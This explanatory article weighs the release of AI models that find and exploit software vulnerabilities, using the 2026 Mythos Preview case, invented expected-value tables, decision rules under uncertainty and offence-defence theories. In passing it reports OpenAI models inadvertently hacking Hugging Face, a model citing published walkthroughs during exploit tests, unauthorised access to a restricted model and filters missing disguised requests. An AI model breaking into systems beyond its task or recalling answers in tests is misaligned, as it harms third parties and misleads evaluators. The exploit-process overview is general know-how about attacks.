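# Weighing the defensive benefits of AI in cybersecurity against offensive risks that cannot yet be checked

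## The decision and why offensive claims are hard to check

Most software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider make a program do things it should not, such as crash, expose private files or run the outsider's code. A flaw of this kind, whether in the software or its configuration, is called a vulnerability, and a working method or program that takes advantage of it is called an exploit. General-purpose AI models can now find vulnerabilities, and the best of them can also write exploits. Defenders use this ability to repair software, but attackers can use it to break in. Developers and governments therefore have to decide who may use such a model. They usually decide while much of the evidence about its danger consists of unverified claims, which may be true but which nobody outside the party making them has yet been able to check.

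Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, faced this decision in April 2026. On 7 April, its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a new model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws it had found still had no patch (a software change that removes a vulnerability). The company therefore withheld the details, which the researchers conceded made some of their claims "difficult to verify". Anthropic kept the model from the general public but, under the name Project Glasswing, gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could start on repairs. Everyone else had to respond without being able to inspect the danger themselves. The Week's *AI arms race*, a digest of press commentary, reports that finance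 ministers from the G7 countries met the heads of banks, and quotes two BBC reporters as saying they did not know enough to tell whether the fears were justified.

Two months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had called this situation an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

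### The life of a vulnerability

In an invented example, a programmer in 2012 gives a free software library the ability to read calendar invitations, and email programs and office servers around the world come to include the library. The code sets aside 256 bytes of memory for an event's title and copies the title in without checking its length. A longer title spills into the neighbouring memory, but nobody notices the flaw for fourteen years.

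A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. An AI model can search for zero-days. In the setup that Carlini and colleagues describe, the model ranks a project's files by how likely each is to contain a bug. Many copies of the model then read the likeliest files, guess at flaws, run the program to test the guesses and write reports. A final copy filters out the trivial findings. The procedure works equally well for attackers and maintainers.

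So far the long title only crashes the calendar program. To take over the machine, an attacker has to shape the spilled bytes to expose memory, then write to a chosen address, then redirect the program to the attacker's own instructions. Modern systems obstruct each step, for example by placing code at random addresses. A finished exploit also helps maintainers decide which reports to handle first. When Anthropic's researchers looked at a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, the source code suggested that a standard protection would make it harmless. Only the attempt to write an exploit revealed that the protection did not apply there.

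An attacker who finds the calendar flaw uses it in secret, while an honest finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes details only after a set time or a patch. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and Anthropic's limit is 90 days plus 45. Models can help by removing duplicate reports, writing out the steps that reproduce a bug and drafting a patch. They can also overwhelm a volunteer maintainer with reports, which is one reason Anthropic hired outside experts to check findings before sending them.

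Next the maintainers release a patch, and the flaw often receives a CVE, a numbered public record of a known vulnerability. The patch protects people who install it, but it also lets others find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. *Open-weight models*, a running series from the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 experiment on Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

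Installing the fix is the slow part. Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations, summarised by CyberScoop, found that they took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully. They fully patched only 26% of the critical flaws in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit. CPO Magazine points out that the data end in October 2025, so they predate the AI models of 2026. In the invented case, a hospital that has not updated its mail server can still be attacked with the long title weeks after the public record lists the flaw as fixed.

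### Finding and exploiting are separate abilities

Finding the calendar flaw mostly requires reading the code and noticing that it doesn't check a length. Exploiting the flaw requires knowing what sits in memory beside those 256 bytes while the program runs, then performing a series of delicate steps correctly and in order. A model can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found 112 bugs that Anthropic's researchers reported to Firefox, and all were genuine. But it turned its discoveries in the browser's JavaScript engine into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

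*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured the gap from outside. Models were given 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, along with the patch for each, and their progress was graded in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Eight publicly available models routinely caused crashes, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed to run arbitrary code, on a single flaw and with OpenAI's own software around it. Mythos Preview did so on 18 flaws.

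An announcement of better "cyber skills" can therefore be right about exploiting flaws but unproven about finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviewed the public evidence as of June, found a clear advance in exploiting flaws. It could not determine how much better Mythos was at finding them, because Project Glasswing had probably also brought a surge of spending on the search.

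### The release options

A developer holding such a model has roughly four options and can combine them.

Under general release with safeguards, anyone can use the model, and filters try to catch dangerous requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the system passes certain cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model. Such filters may miss an attacker's disguised request. They may also refuse a defender in the middle of an incident, because a defender's question about whether a flaw is exploitable looks much like an attacker's.

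Restricted release gives the model only to vetted users, such as maintainers of important software. At the same launch, Anthropic gave a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model, as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The aim is to give defenders a head start, meaning time with a capability before attackers obtain an equal one. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, represents this by assuming that the attacker stays one model generation behind. In practice, the developer has little control over how long the head start lasts. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for favouring defenders in this way, accepts that adversaries can steal advanced models, build their own, or use open ones just behind the frontier. Vetting can also fail. Soon after the April announcement, Anthropic was investigating how a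 group of users had got into Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems.

Delay keeps the model, or its findings, from everyone outside the developer. It allows time for repairs, but defenders go without whatever the model would have found for them. Governments may want delay more than developers do. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied publicly that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

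The remaining option is to publish an open-weight model. Anyone can download its parameters, so nobody can undo the release. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but acknowledges that users gain privacy, lower costs and a system that no provider can switch off. One developer's open release also shortens every other developer's head start. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two recent open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

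*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight release, proposes that developers record the decision in a memorandum. The memorandum would set a time horizon, list the kinds of actor affected, give each kind's probability of access under restriction and under release, and say what would reopen the decision. Nearly every entry requires evidence that is hard to get, because it concerns attackers or an unreleased model.

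### Why the claims stay unverified

The most obvious reason offensive claims are hard to check is that publishing the proof would do damage. If Anthropic had published its evidence in April, attackers would have received working instructions for attacking systems that nobody could yet repair. Anthropic instead published hash commitments, which are fingerprints of secret documents that can later prove the documents existed unchanged at that date. Until the documents are released, nobody can tell from the fingerprints what they contain; Carlini and colleagues note that the files "could be empty". By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's (2026) public ledger held 7,349 entries, each of which names the affected project only when its disclosure window closes.

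In July 2026 Anthropic published a full paper on an attack against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that no live system depended on, so any specialist could examine the method. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery, so readers outside the two companies and the US government have to take the announcement on trust.

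Access is a separate problem, since an outsider can test a restricted model only with its owner's permission. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiments under the companies' trusted-access programmes and obtained the Mythos Preview results in collaboration with Anthropic. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the paper. Lee and Brumley also needed an agreement with Anthropic, and they published transcripts only of their runs with public models. This is real outside evidence, but a third party cannot easily repeat it.

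Tests also go out of date. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on several established tests, and a test cannot show which of two models is stronger when both score near the maximum. Epoch AI attributes the dispute over whether GPT-5.5 had equalled Mythos Preview partly to this problem and partly to people comparing GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. When a test uses old flaws, a model may also recall the answer instead of working it out. In a few cases, Mythos Preview cited published walkthroughs of the Linux flaws it was supposed to exploit. Bengio and colleagues add that tests can also understate danger when evaluators fail to draw out a model's full capabilities.

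Attackers do not publish their methods, and investigators who see a break-in can rarely say with confidence whether AI helped. A rise in recorded attacks may mean only that detection has improved.

Finally, the companies making the claims have something to gain. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as courting investors while reassuring governments about risk. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it. Tom's Hardware called the April announcement a sales pitch and objected that the "thousands" of severe flaws were extrapolated from 198 human-reviewed reports. The objection about the sample is fair, and Anthropic had disclosed the figure itself. The commercial motive is a reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence that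 the claim is false. Epoch AI examined the capabilities and concluded that they were more than hype.

### Four claims that people run together

The most modest claim is that a model can do something in a test. Many evaluators use a capture-the-flag task, in which the model must break into a practice system to reach a hidden piece of text. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network for testing multi-step attacks or defences. Success shows what the model can do under the test's conditions, which may be lenient. For example, Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits worked against a test setup without the real browser's sandbox and other protections.

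The claim that the model can succeed against defended systems is stronger. Wang and colleagues switched standard protections on and off and found that the protections cut success rates substantially, but not to zero. Evidence from real networks is more convincing. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so at least one working company's defences failed.

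Neither result establishes added capability, which is what a model lets someone do beyond what they could already do with other models, tools or people. Mythos Preview exploited the FreeBSD flaw without human guidance, but an independent security firm had shown that the older Opus 4.6 could exploit it with a human guiding it. In this case, the newer model only removed the need for a guide, which helps a novice a great deal but an expert team rather little.

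Whether real harm will rise depends on who obtains the model, whether criminals change methods that already work, and how quickly defenders install patches. Google's researchers track the average time from a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives their figures as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. Negative numbers mean that, on average, attacks began before the patch existed. Most of that fall came well before Mythos Preview, so a further fall in 2026 would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

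Some sceptics made the reverse mistake, arguing that the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated because the release of GPT-5.5 had brought no catastrophe. A few weeks without a catastrophe are little evidence of what either model can do.

Claims of defensive benefit need the same separation. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, said that the newest models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on one's own systems) in under three weeks. Outsiders cannot check this claim any more easily than they could check Anthropic's exploits. Finding a flaw also does not by itself protect users. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629 of them. It cautions that a released patch may not be widely installed. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an independent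 check, and these may include false alarms.

The broadest defensive claim is about the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker gains from a given tool compared with a defender. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run but accept that attackers could gain more in the short term. No test available in April 2026 could have confirmed this forecast.

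## A worked calculation of release, restriction and delay

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A bet that wins $10 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $4 if it lands tails has an expected value of $3. No single toss pays $3, but the figure lets someone compare the bet with other bets or with not betting.

The same arithmetic can compare release options before anyone knows whether a claim about offensive capability is true. Suppose a developer says its new model can break into well-defended systems, and let p be the probability that the claim is true. The numbers in this table are invented. They represent benefit to society minus harm, relative to withholding the model, which therefore scores zero.

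| Choice | If the claim is false | If the claim is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | +10 | −40 | 10 − 50p |
| Restricted release | +4 | +12 | 4 + 8p |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the claim is false, the model is an ordinary useful tool, and releasing it to more people does more good. If the claim is true, general release gives attackers a powerful tool before defenders have repaired anything, while restricted release gives defenders that tool and some time to use it.

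General release beats restriction when 10 − 50p is greater than 4 + 8p, or when p is below 6/58, about 10%. The threshold is so low because releasing a dangerous model loses 52 units compared with restricting it, while restricting a harmless one loses only 6 compared with releasing it. Someone who is 80% sure that the developer is exaggerating should therefore still prefer restriction, which has an expected value of 5.6 at p = 0.2, compared with zero for general release.

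Withholding does worse than restriction in both columns. Decision theorists say that restriction "dominates" withholding, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus that nobody should choose a dominated option. Withholding is worth considering only if restriction might fail.

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly work differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that its members usually set capability thresholds, such as the ability to carry out a whole attack without human help, and add safeguards when a model crosses one. It concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. In the example, evidence about capability changes only p. The 10% comes from the payoffs, so two equally capable models can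 call for different decisions if their release would do different amounts of good or harm.

### Changing one assumption at a time

If attackers will soon have an equally capable model anyway, from a rival developer or by theft, much of the harm would happen whatever this developer did, so general release adds less to it. If the −40 becomes −10, the threshold rises from 10% to 6/28, or about 21%.

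In the example, −40 shrinks to −10 only if three quarters of the harm would have come from people who did not need this release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or find a substitute, from opportunists, who mostly get the capability only when somebody makes it public. Even if a spy agency already has an equivalent, general release can still give the capability to thousands of petty criminals.

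The +12 for restriction is also uncertain, because it assumes that defenders finish their repairs in time. The same study gives a formula for the chance that they do, treating both sides' waiting times as random. If defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and attackers find a substitute in three months on average, defenders finish within a one-year window, and before attackers find a substitute, only about 11% of the time. Keeping the model private forever would barely raise that chance, because the time attackers need to find a substitute doesn't depend on how long the model stays private. Outside evaluators should measure how long the head start lasts.

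Suppose, pessimistically, that restriction yields +12 only when defenders win that race and nothing when they lose. Its average payoff if the claim is true then falls from 12 to about 1.3. The threshold for general release rises only from about 10% to 13%, because a short head start removes most of the benefit of restriction but does not reduce the harm of arming attackers.

A leak is more damaging to the case for restriction. At p = 0.3, restriction is worth 6.4 units and general release −5. Let q be the chance that the model escapes from the vetted group and brings the full −40 if the claim is true. The expected value of restriction is then 6.4 − 15.6q. When q exceeds about 41%, this is negative and withholding is better. A few unauthorised users, like those who reached Mythos Preview through a vendor, would probably do far less harm than a stolen copy in general circulation, so q does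 not cover breaches of that kind.

### What a test is worth before the decision

A developer or government can also wait for better evidence. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of learning the answer to an uncertain question before choosing. For a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes, this value is the expected value of choosing with the information minus the expected value of choosing without it.

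At p = 0.3 and with no test, the best choice is restriction, worth 6.4. With a perfect test, the developer would release the model generally if the claim was false and restrict it if the claim was true. The average result would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12, or 10.6, so the test is worth 4.2 units. All of that gain comes from cases in which the claim is false and the developer can release a harmless model generally, since the developer would have restricted the model anyway if the claim was true.

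Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that a test catches 90% of true claims and wrongly flags 20% of false ones. In 1,000 such decisions, about 300 claims would be true and 700 false:

| Result of the test | Claim true | Claim false | Best choice | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags danger | 270 | 140 | Restricted release | 3.8 |
| Finds no danger | 30 | 560 | General release | 4.4 |

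The total is 8.2, so the test is worth 1.8 units, less than half as much as a perfect one. Waiting for it is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 1.8 units of benefit. If each week of delay loses 0.1 units, a figure invented for this example, the test would have to finish within 18 weeks. The delay loses less if vetted defenders can use the model in the meantime, because only the extra benefits of general release are postponed.

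Missed dangers reduce a test's value much faster than false alarms do. If this test caught only 78% of true claims, it would be worth almost nothing, because even a clean result would leave too much risk to justify general release, so the decision would be restriction whatever the test found. Similarly, if testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, their report can be long and careful and still give no good reason to change the decision.

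*The Oracle's Gambit* calculates the developer's payoff as the defenders' welfare minus a fixed penalty for every week that the developer keeps its AI model from attackers. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks when defenders had two vulnerabilities to deal with and 12 weeks when they had one. These figures depend on a weekly penalty of 0.05 units, which the researchers chose because no public data could supply it. A higher penalty shortens the head start. The researchers present the result as support for giving defenders early access, not as a precise recommendation of 24 weeks.

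### Discounting an interested party

So far p has been 0.3 regardless of who made the claim. A developer that profits from attention might announce a dangerous capability even on weak evidence. The announcement should still change p, but only to the extent that the developer is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false.

Suppose the developer would make the claim in 90% of cases where it is true and 50% of cases where it is false. With a starting probability of 0.3, the developer would make 270 true announcements and 350 false ones in 1,000 cases. After hearing one, the listener should believe it with probability 270/620, or about 0.44. If the developer made the claim in only 5% of cases where it is false, the same announcement would raise the probability to about 0.89. If the developer made the claim equally often whether it was true or false, the announcement would provide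 no evidence and the probability would stay at 0.3.

A commercial motive therefore matters through its effect on the 50%. Knowing that a company is about to sell shares isn't enough to establish how often it would falsely make this kind of claim. Its past record is better evidence, and so is anything that would make a false claim damaging to the company, such as a hash commitment that outsiders will eventually be able to open. Five interviews in which the same executives describe the same internal test are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

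An outside test helps more because its result depends less on the developer's interests. If the imperfect test above flags danger after the announcement, the probability rises from 0.44 to about 0.78. If it finds none, the probability falls to about 0.09, just below the threshold for general release. These figures assume that the tester's errors are independent of the developer's, which is doubtful when the developer supplies the access, the software around the model and some of the co-authors.

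A developer's silence, or its assurance that a model is safe, should be discounted as much as its warning that a model is dangerous. At the invented rates, silence would lower p from 0.3 to about 0.08, and general release would become the better choice. But a developer that wanted to sell its model widely might keep quiet because the model was dangerous. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* represents this conflict by giving a private developer a payoff equal to its profit minus only a share of the harm. If the developer in the example counted a tenth of the harm to others and the rest of the table stayed the same, its payoff of −40 would become −4. It would then favour general release at any p below about 27%, although the threshold for society is 10%.

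### Choosing without a probability

Many people will object that 0.3 is a guess made to look precise. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that such uncertainty is real and may include problems raised by AI. Several decision rules do not require probabilities.

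The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. In the original table this is restriction, whose worst result is +4. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, uses the amount by which each result falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. If the claim is true, general release does 52 units worse than restriction, so its regret is 52. The largest regret is 6 for restriction and 12 for withholding. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again restriction.

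In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff made the best-known objection to minimax regret, that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose that the developer's claim is certainly true and that a leak would cause a loss of 14 units, less than before. Restriction yields +12 without a leak and −14 with one, while withholding yields zero either way. The largest regret is 14 for restriction and 12 for withholding, so the rule picks withholding. A third option, a much wider access programme, would yield +20 without a leak and −60 with one. The rule rejects it, because its largest regret is 60. But withholding now forgoes a possible +20, so its largest regret rises to 20. Restriction's stays at 14, so the rule switches to restriction.

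*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that reversals of this kind are very widespread. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the economist Charles Manski argues that such consistency is no virtue in itself and that the effect on welfare is what counts. He also points out that people often cannot state a credible starting probability, and that Bayesians have not agreed on a default one. When minimax regret picks a single option, no other option dominates it, so the rule avoids plainly bad choices. This is less reassuring when interested parties write the list of options, since a company could change the recommendation by proposing a programme it never expected to run. Anyone using the rule for a release decision should therefore settle the list first.

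Ignoring probabilities also lets a very unlikely outcome determine the decision. Adding a possible leak with a loss of 40 to the original numbers makes both maximin and minimax regret recommend withholding, whether the chance of a leak is 40% or one in a million. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because in some cases no amount of relevant evidence can change its recommendation. These rules are most useful for identifying which outcome determines a decision. Once someone can give even a rough range for the probability, ignoring that range discards information.

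### Precaution

The precautionary principle has no single wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, the Rio version would stop a government from doing nothing merely because a claimed risk is unverified. The Wingspread version would require a developer to show that general release was safe enough.

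The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turns precaution into a decision rule by limiting maximin to cases that meet four conditions. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the options they reject have unacceptable possible outcomes, and the threat is realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who examines the last condition, notes that precaution should not be a response to every imaginable catastrophe.

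The claim that a model can break into defended systems is realistic enough in 2026. The other conditions are harder to meet if the cautious option is to withhold the model. Withholding would give up benefits such as repairs to software in hospitals and banks, which few people would regard as unimportant. It also does not guarantee a safe minimum, because attackers may get an equal model elsewhere while defenders have none.

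Sunstein mainly objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. If any possible risk calls for a ban, the principle forbids releasing the model, because attackers could use it, and also forbids withholding it, because unrepaired flaws could let attackers in. Defenders of precaution reply that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. A sensible version also requires checking that the precaution does not create a larger danger.

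The precautionary principle fits asbestos better than it fits AI models that find vulnerabilities. Banning asbestos does not cause lung disease, but withholding such a model from defenders can lead to the same break-ins that withholding it is meant to prevent. The principle still gives good reason to act before there is proof, but it does not show whether to restrict the model, withhold it or speed up repairs. Choosing among these requires comparing their harms.

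Philosophers also disagree about which rule expresses precaution. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and a chemical might save it but would certainly harm the animals that drink there. Under minimax regret, we should add the chemical, because we would most regret letting the lake die when we could have saved it. Under maximin, we should leave the lake alone, because adding the chemical risks the worst outcome, a dead lake and harmed animals. Hansson regards leaving it alone as the precautionary choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. An argument over whether "precaution" means keeping a model from attackers or getting it to defenders has the same structure.

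### Keeping reversible options

A developer can widen a restricted release later but cannot recall an open-weight model. The original table omits the value of this flexibility because it treats every choice as final.

At p = 0.08, general release is worth 6 units in the table and restriction about 4.6. If the result of the imperfect test is due in a few months, a developer can restrict the model first, then move to general release after a clean result or keep the restriction after a warning. That plan is worth about 8.6 units minus the loss from waiting, so it beats immediate, irrevocable release if that loss is less than about 2.6 units, even though p is below the 10% threshold. General release through the developer's own servers falls between these two options, because the developer can withdraw the model later but cannot undo past attacks or take back exploits that users have saved.

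Delay can also have irreversible consequences. If criminals empty a company's accounts through a flaw that the model would have found, releasing the model later does not help that company. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* assigns a one-time loss to open-weight release but also allows for lasting losses under controlled access, such as a break-in at the provider or political capture of the system. The study ranked four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access ranked first in 25.8% of the combinations where its lasting losses were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% of those where they were in the highest quarter.

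But keeping an option open is worth the lost benefits only while useful information is on its way. A restriction with a review date, a named test and a stated result that would end it can meet that condition. An indefinite restriction gives up benefits every month and may produce no useful information.

### The size of the harm

Most of these results depend on the −40, and nobody has verified a real number to replace it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate one. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage from each success, then compares the totals with and without AI. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, based on victim surveys from two countries and figures on security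 spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which the paper treats as a lower bound.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that restricted access would have to cut attackers' effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would give them to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. The figure depends on attack volumes, success rates and access effects that they chose for illustration. Even if all of those were right, the interval around the cybercrime estimate alone would give a range of about $13 billion to $130 billion.

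Applying the same proportional range to the −40 in the invented example gives values from −8 to −80. The last row of this table goes beyond that range, using an assumed harm ten times the original. The two right-hand columns keep p at 0.3.

| Harm if attackers get the model | General release is best when p is below | Withholding beats restriction when the chance of a leak exceeds | Value of the imperfect test |
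|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 23% | never | 2.8 |
| −40 | 10% | 41% | 1.8 |
| −80 | 6% | 23% | 0.6 |
| −400 | 1.4% | 5% | 0 |

With a harm of 8, restriction is better than withholding even if a leak is certain, but with a harm of 400, a 6% chance of a leak is enough to favour withholding. The imperfect test also becomes useless at the higher harm, because a clean result still leaves about a 5% chance that the claim is true, which is too high for general release. A larger possible harm therefore requires a more accurate test, and two people with the same evidence can justifiably reach different decisions, one to release and the other to withhold, if they disagree only about the size of the harm.

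More elaborate models have the same weakness. When *Who Does Withholding Delay?* varied its assumptions within narrow ranges, controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of cases. Changing only the analyst's choice of ranges, from narrow to wide, raised the figure to 32.3%.

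## Theories of whether attackers or defenders gain more

The −40 in the worked example depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool. Military strategists asked this question about armies long before it arose in cybersecurity, and their rule of thumb is that an invader needs three soldiers for every defender. Many writers on cybersecurity believe attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds no consensus after decades of debate.

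### A program with a hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. For software, they count the zero-days an attacker can expect to hold, meaning flaws the attacker has found and the defender has not. They assume the program has a fixed number of flaws, the two sides search independently, and doubling a side's effort doubles the number of flaws it finds until none are left. A flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker because the defender repairs it.

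If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the defender has a 10% chance of having found any given flaw the attacker found, so the attacker expects to have 9 zero-days, or flaws the defender hasn't found. If each side finds 50, the attacker expects to have 25. That number falls back to 9 if each side finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. In general, if the attacker finds A of N flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker expects to have A × (1 − D/N) zero-days.

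More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border, which an army can march around until the wall is finished. Even with twice the defender's resources, an attacker who holds 50 zero-days when the defender has found 50 flaws will hold none once the defender has found them all.

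In this argument, "first" and "later" refer to amounts of searching, not dates. A sudden leap in AI could take both sides from finding 10 flaws to finding 95, and the attacker's expected zero-days would fall from 9 to about 5 without reaching the peak. A smaller leap, from 10 to 50, would nearly triple that number.

A fall from 25 zero-days to 9 also may not prevent any break-ins if one flaw is enough to get in. It matters more for attacks that need several flaws at once, such as Stuxnet, the program that used four Windows zero-days to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

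### Overlap, patches and new code

The two sides may find many of the same flaws, especially if they use the same AI model. If the defender is certain to have found half of the attacker's flaws, and the other half are random as before, the attacker's peak of 25 zero-days falls to 12.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human researchers do, which would favour defenders. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that AI output may instead be random enough for two searches to find different flaws.

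Lohn gives an example that shows how much depends on whether the attacker's and defender's AIs find the same weaknesses. The defender's AI finds and repairs a million weaknesses, while the attacker's less capable AI finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a pool of 1,001,000 (an invented total), the attacker should still expect to find about one weakness that the defender missed. If the defender's AI finds everything that the attacker's does, the attacker is left with none.

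The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but a patch protects only those who install it. This table extends the example to show how many of the flaws the attacker found remain exploitable at organisations that have installed different shares of the available patches.

| Flaws found by each side | All patches installed | 60% installed | 30% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
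| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 | 43 |
| 90 | 9 | 41 | 66 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 70 |

The later gain for defenders almost disappears when an organisation installs only 60% of patches. If it installs half or fewer, every increase in searching for vulnerabilities leaves it more exposed.

Suppose defenders have removed the original 100 flaws, but each release adds 20 more. If each side finds half of the new flaws, the attacker gets 5 zero-days per release. If better tools let each side find 90%, the attacker gets about 2. But if those tools also help programmers write five times as much code with flaws at the same rate, the attacker gets 9. In the policy brief *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn considers it almost certain that AI will increase the amount of code that needs protecting.

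Garfinkel and Dafoe think that some contests never turn in the defender's favour. In missile defence, they expect the attacker to keep gaining as both sides add weapons. If each incoming missile meets one interceptor that works 80% of the time, an average of 2 out of 10 missiles get through, and 20 out of 100. A wall can be finished, but there is no number of interceptors that completes a missile defence. Software is more like missile defence if it grows as fast as the search for its flaws. However, software defenders can search new code before they release it, an advantage that missile crews lack.

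### Skill and cost

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) argues against sweeping claims about who has the advantage in cyberspace, because the balance exists only between particular opponents with particular skills and technologies. She defines it as the value of an attack to the attacker minus its cost, compared with the value of defence to the defender minus its cost. Skilled organisations spend less to get the same result, so two hospitals that run identical software can be in very different positions against the same gang.

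Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, which she estimates probably cost the attackers more than it cost the defenders and achieved relatively little. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, she attributes attackers' apparent advantage mostly to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders. Stuxnet is weak evidence about ordinary crime, because damaging machinery is harder than stealing files. Slayton herself argues that attackers' advantages shrink when they target physical infrastructure.

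AI complicates her argument because it can supply some of the skill. A model can help a novice learn how to corrupt memory and a small hospital learn how to configure a server, but it cannot give the hospital's technicians permission to shut down a ward's computers for an update. If technical skill becomes easy for everyone to obtain, management may explain more of why attackers break into some organisations and not others.

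### What AI changes

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, then considered how AI at different levels of ability would affect each argument. AI seems likely to make the most difference to six of them. He calls his assessments preliminary and does not try to add them up.

One advantage defenders have is that they decide which software to run, who can reach it and what it may do. Large companies use this control well, but most other organisations do not. Expert-level AI could give a small organisation similar protection, and might even make it harder to attack than a large company because it has fewer systems to defend. AI could also help defenders write software with a mathematical proof that certain kinds of flaw are absent. Even a superhuman attacker could not break such software directly, although it might attack the hardware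 or another assumption behind the proof.

Defenders can also watch their own networks, but their systems produce more records than people can read. AI can examine more of them, including overnight at organisations that cannot afford night staff. Attackers may learn to deceive the AI, and Lohn notes that AI systems have historically become easier to manipulate as they became more capable.

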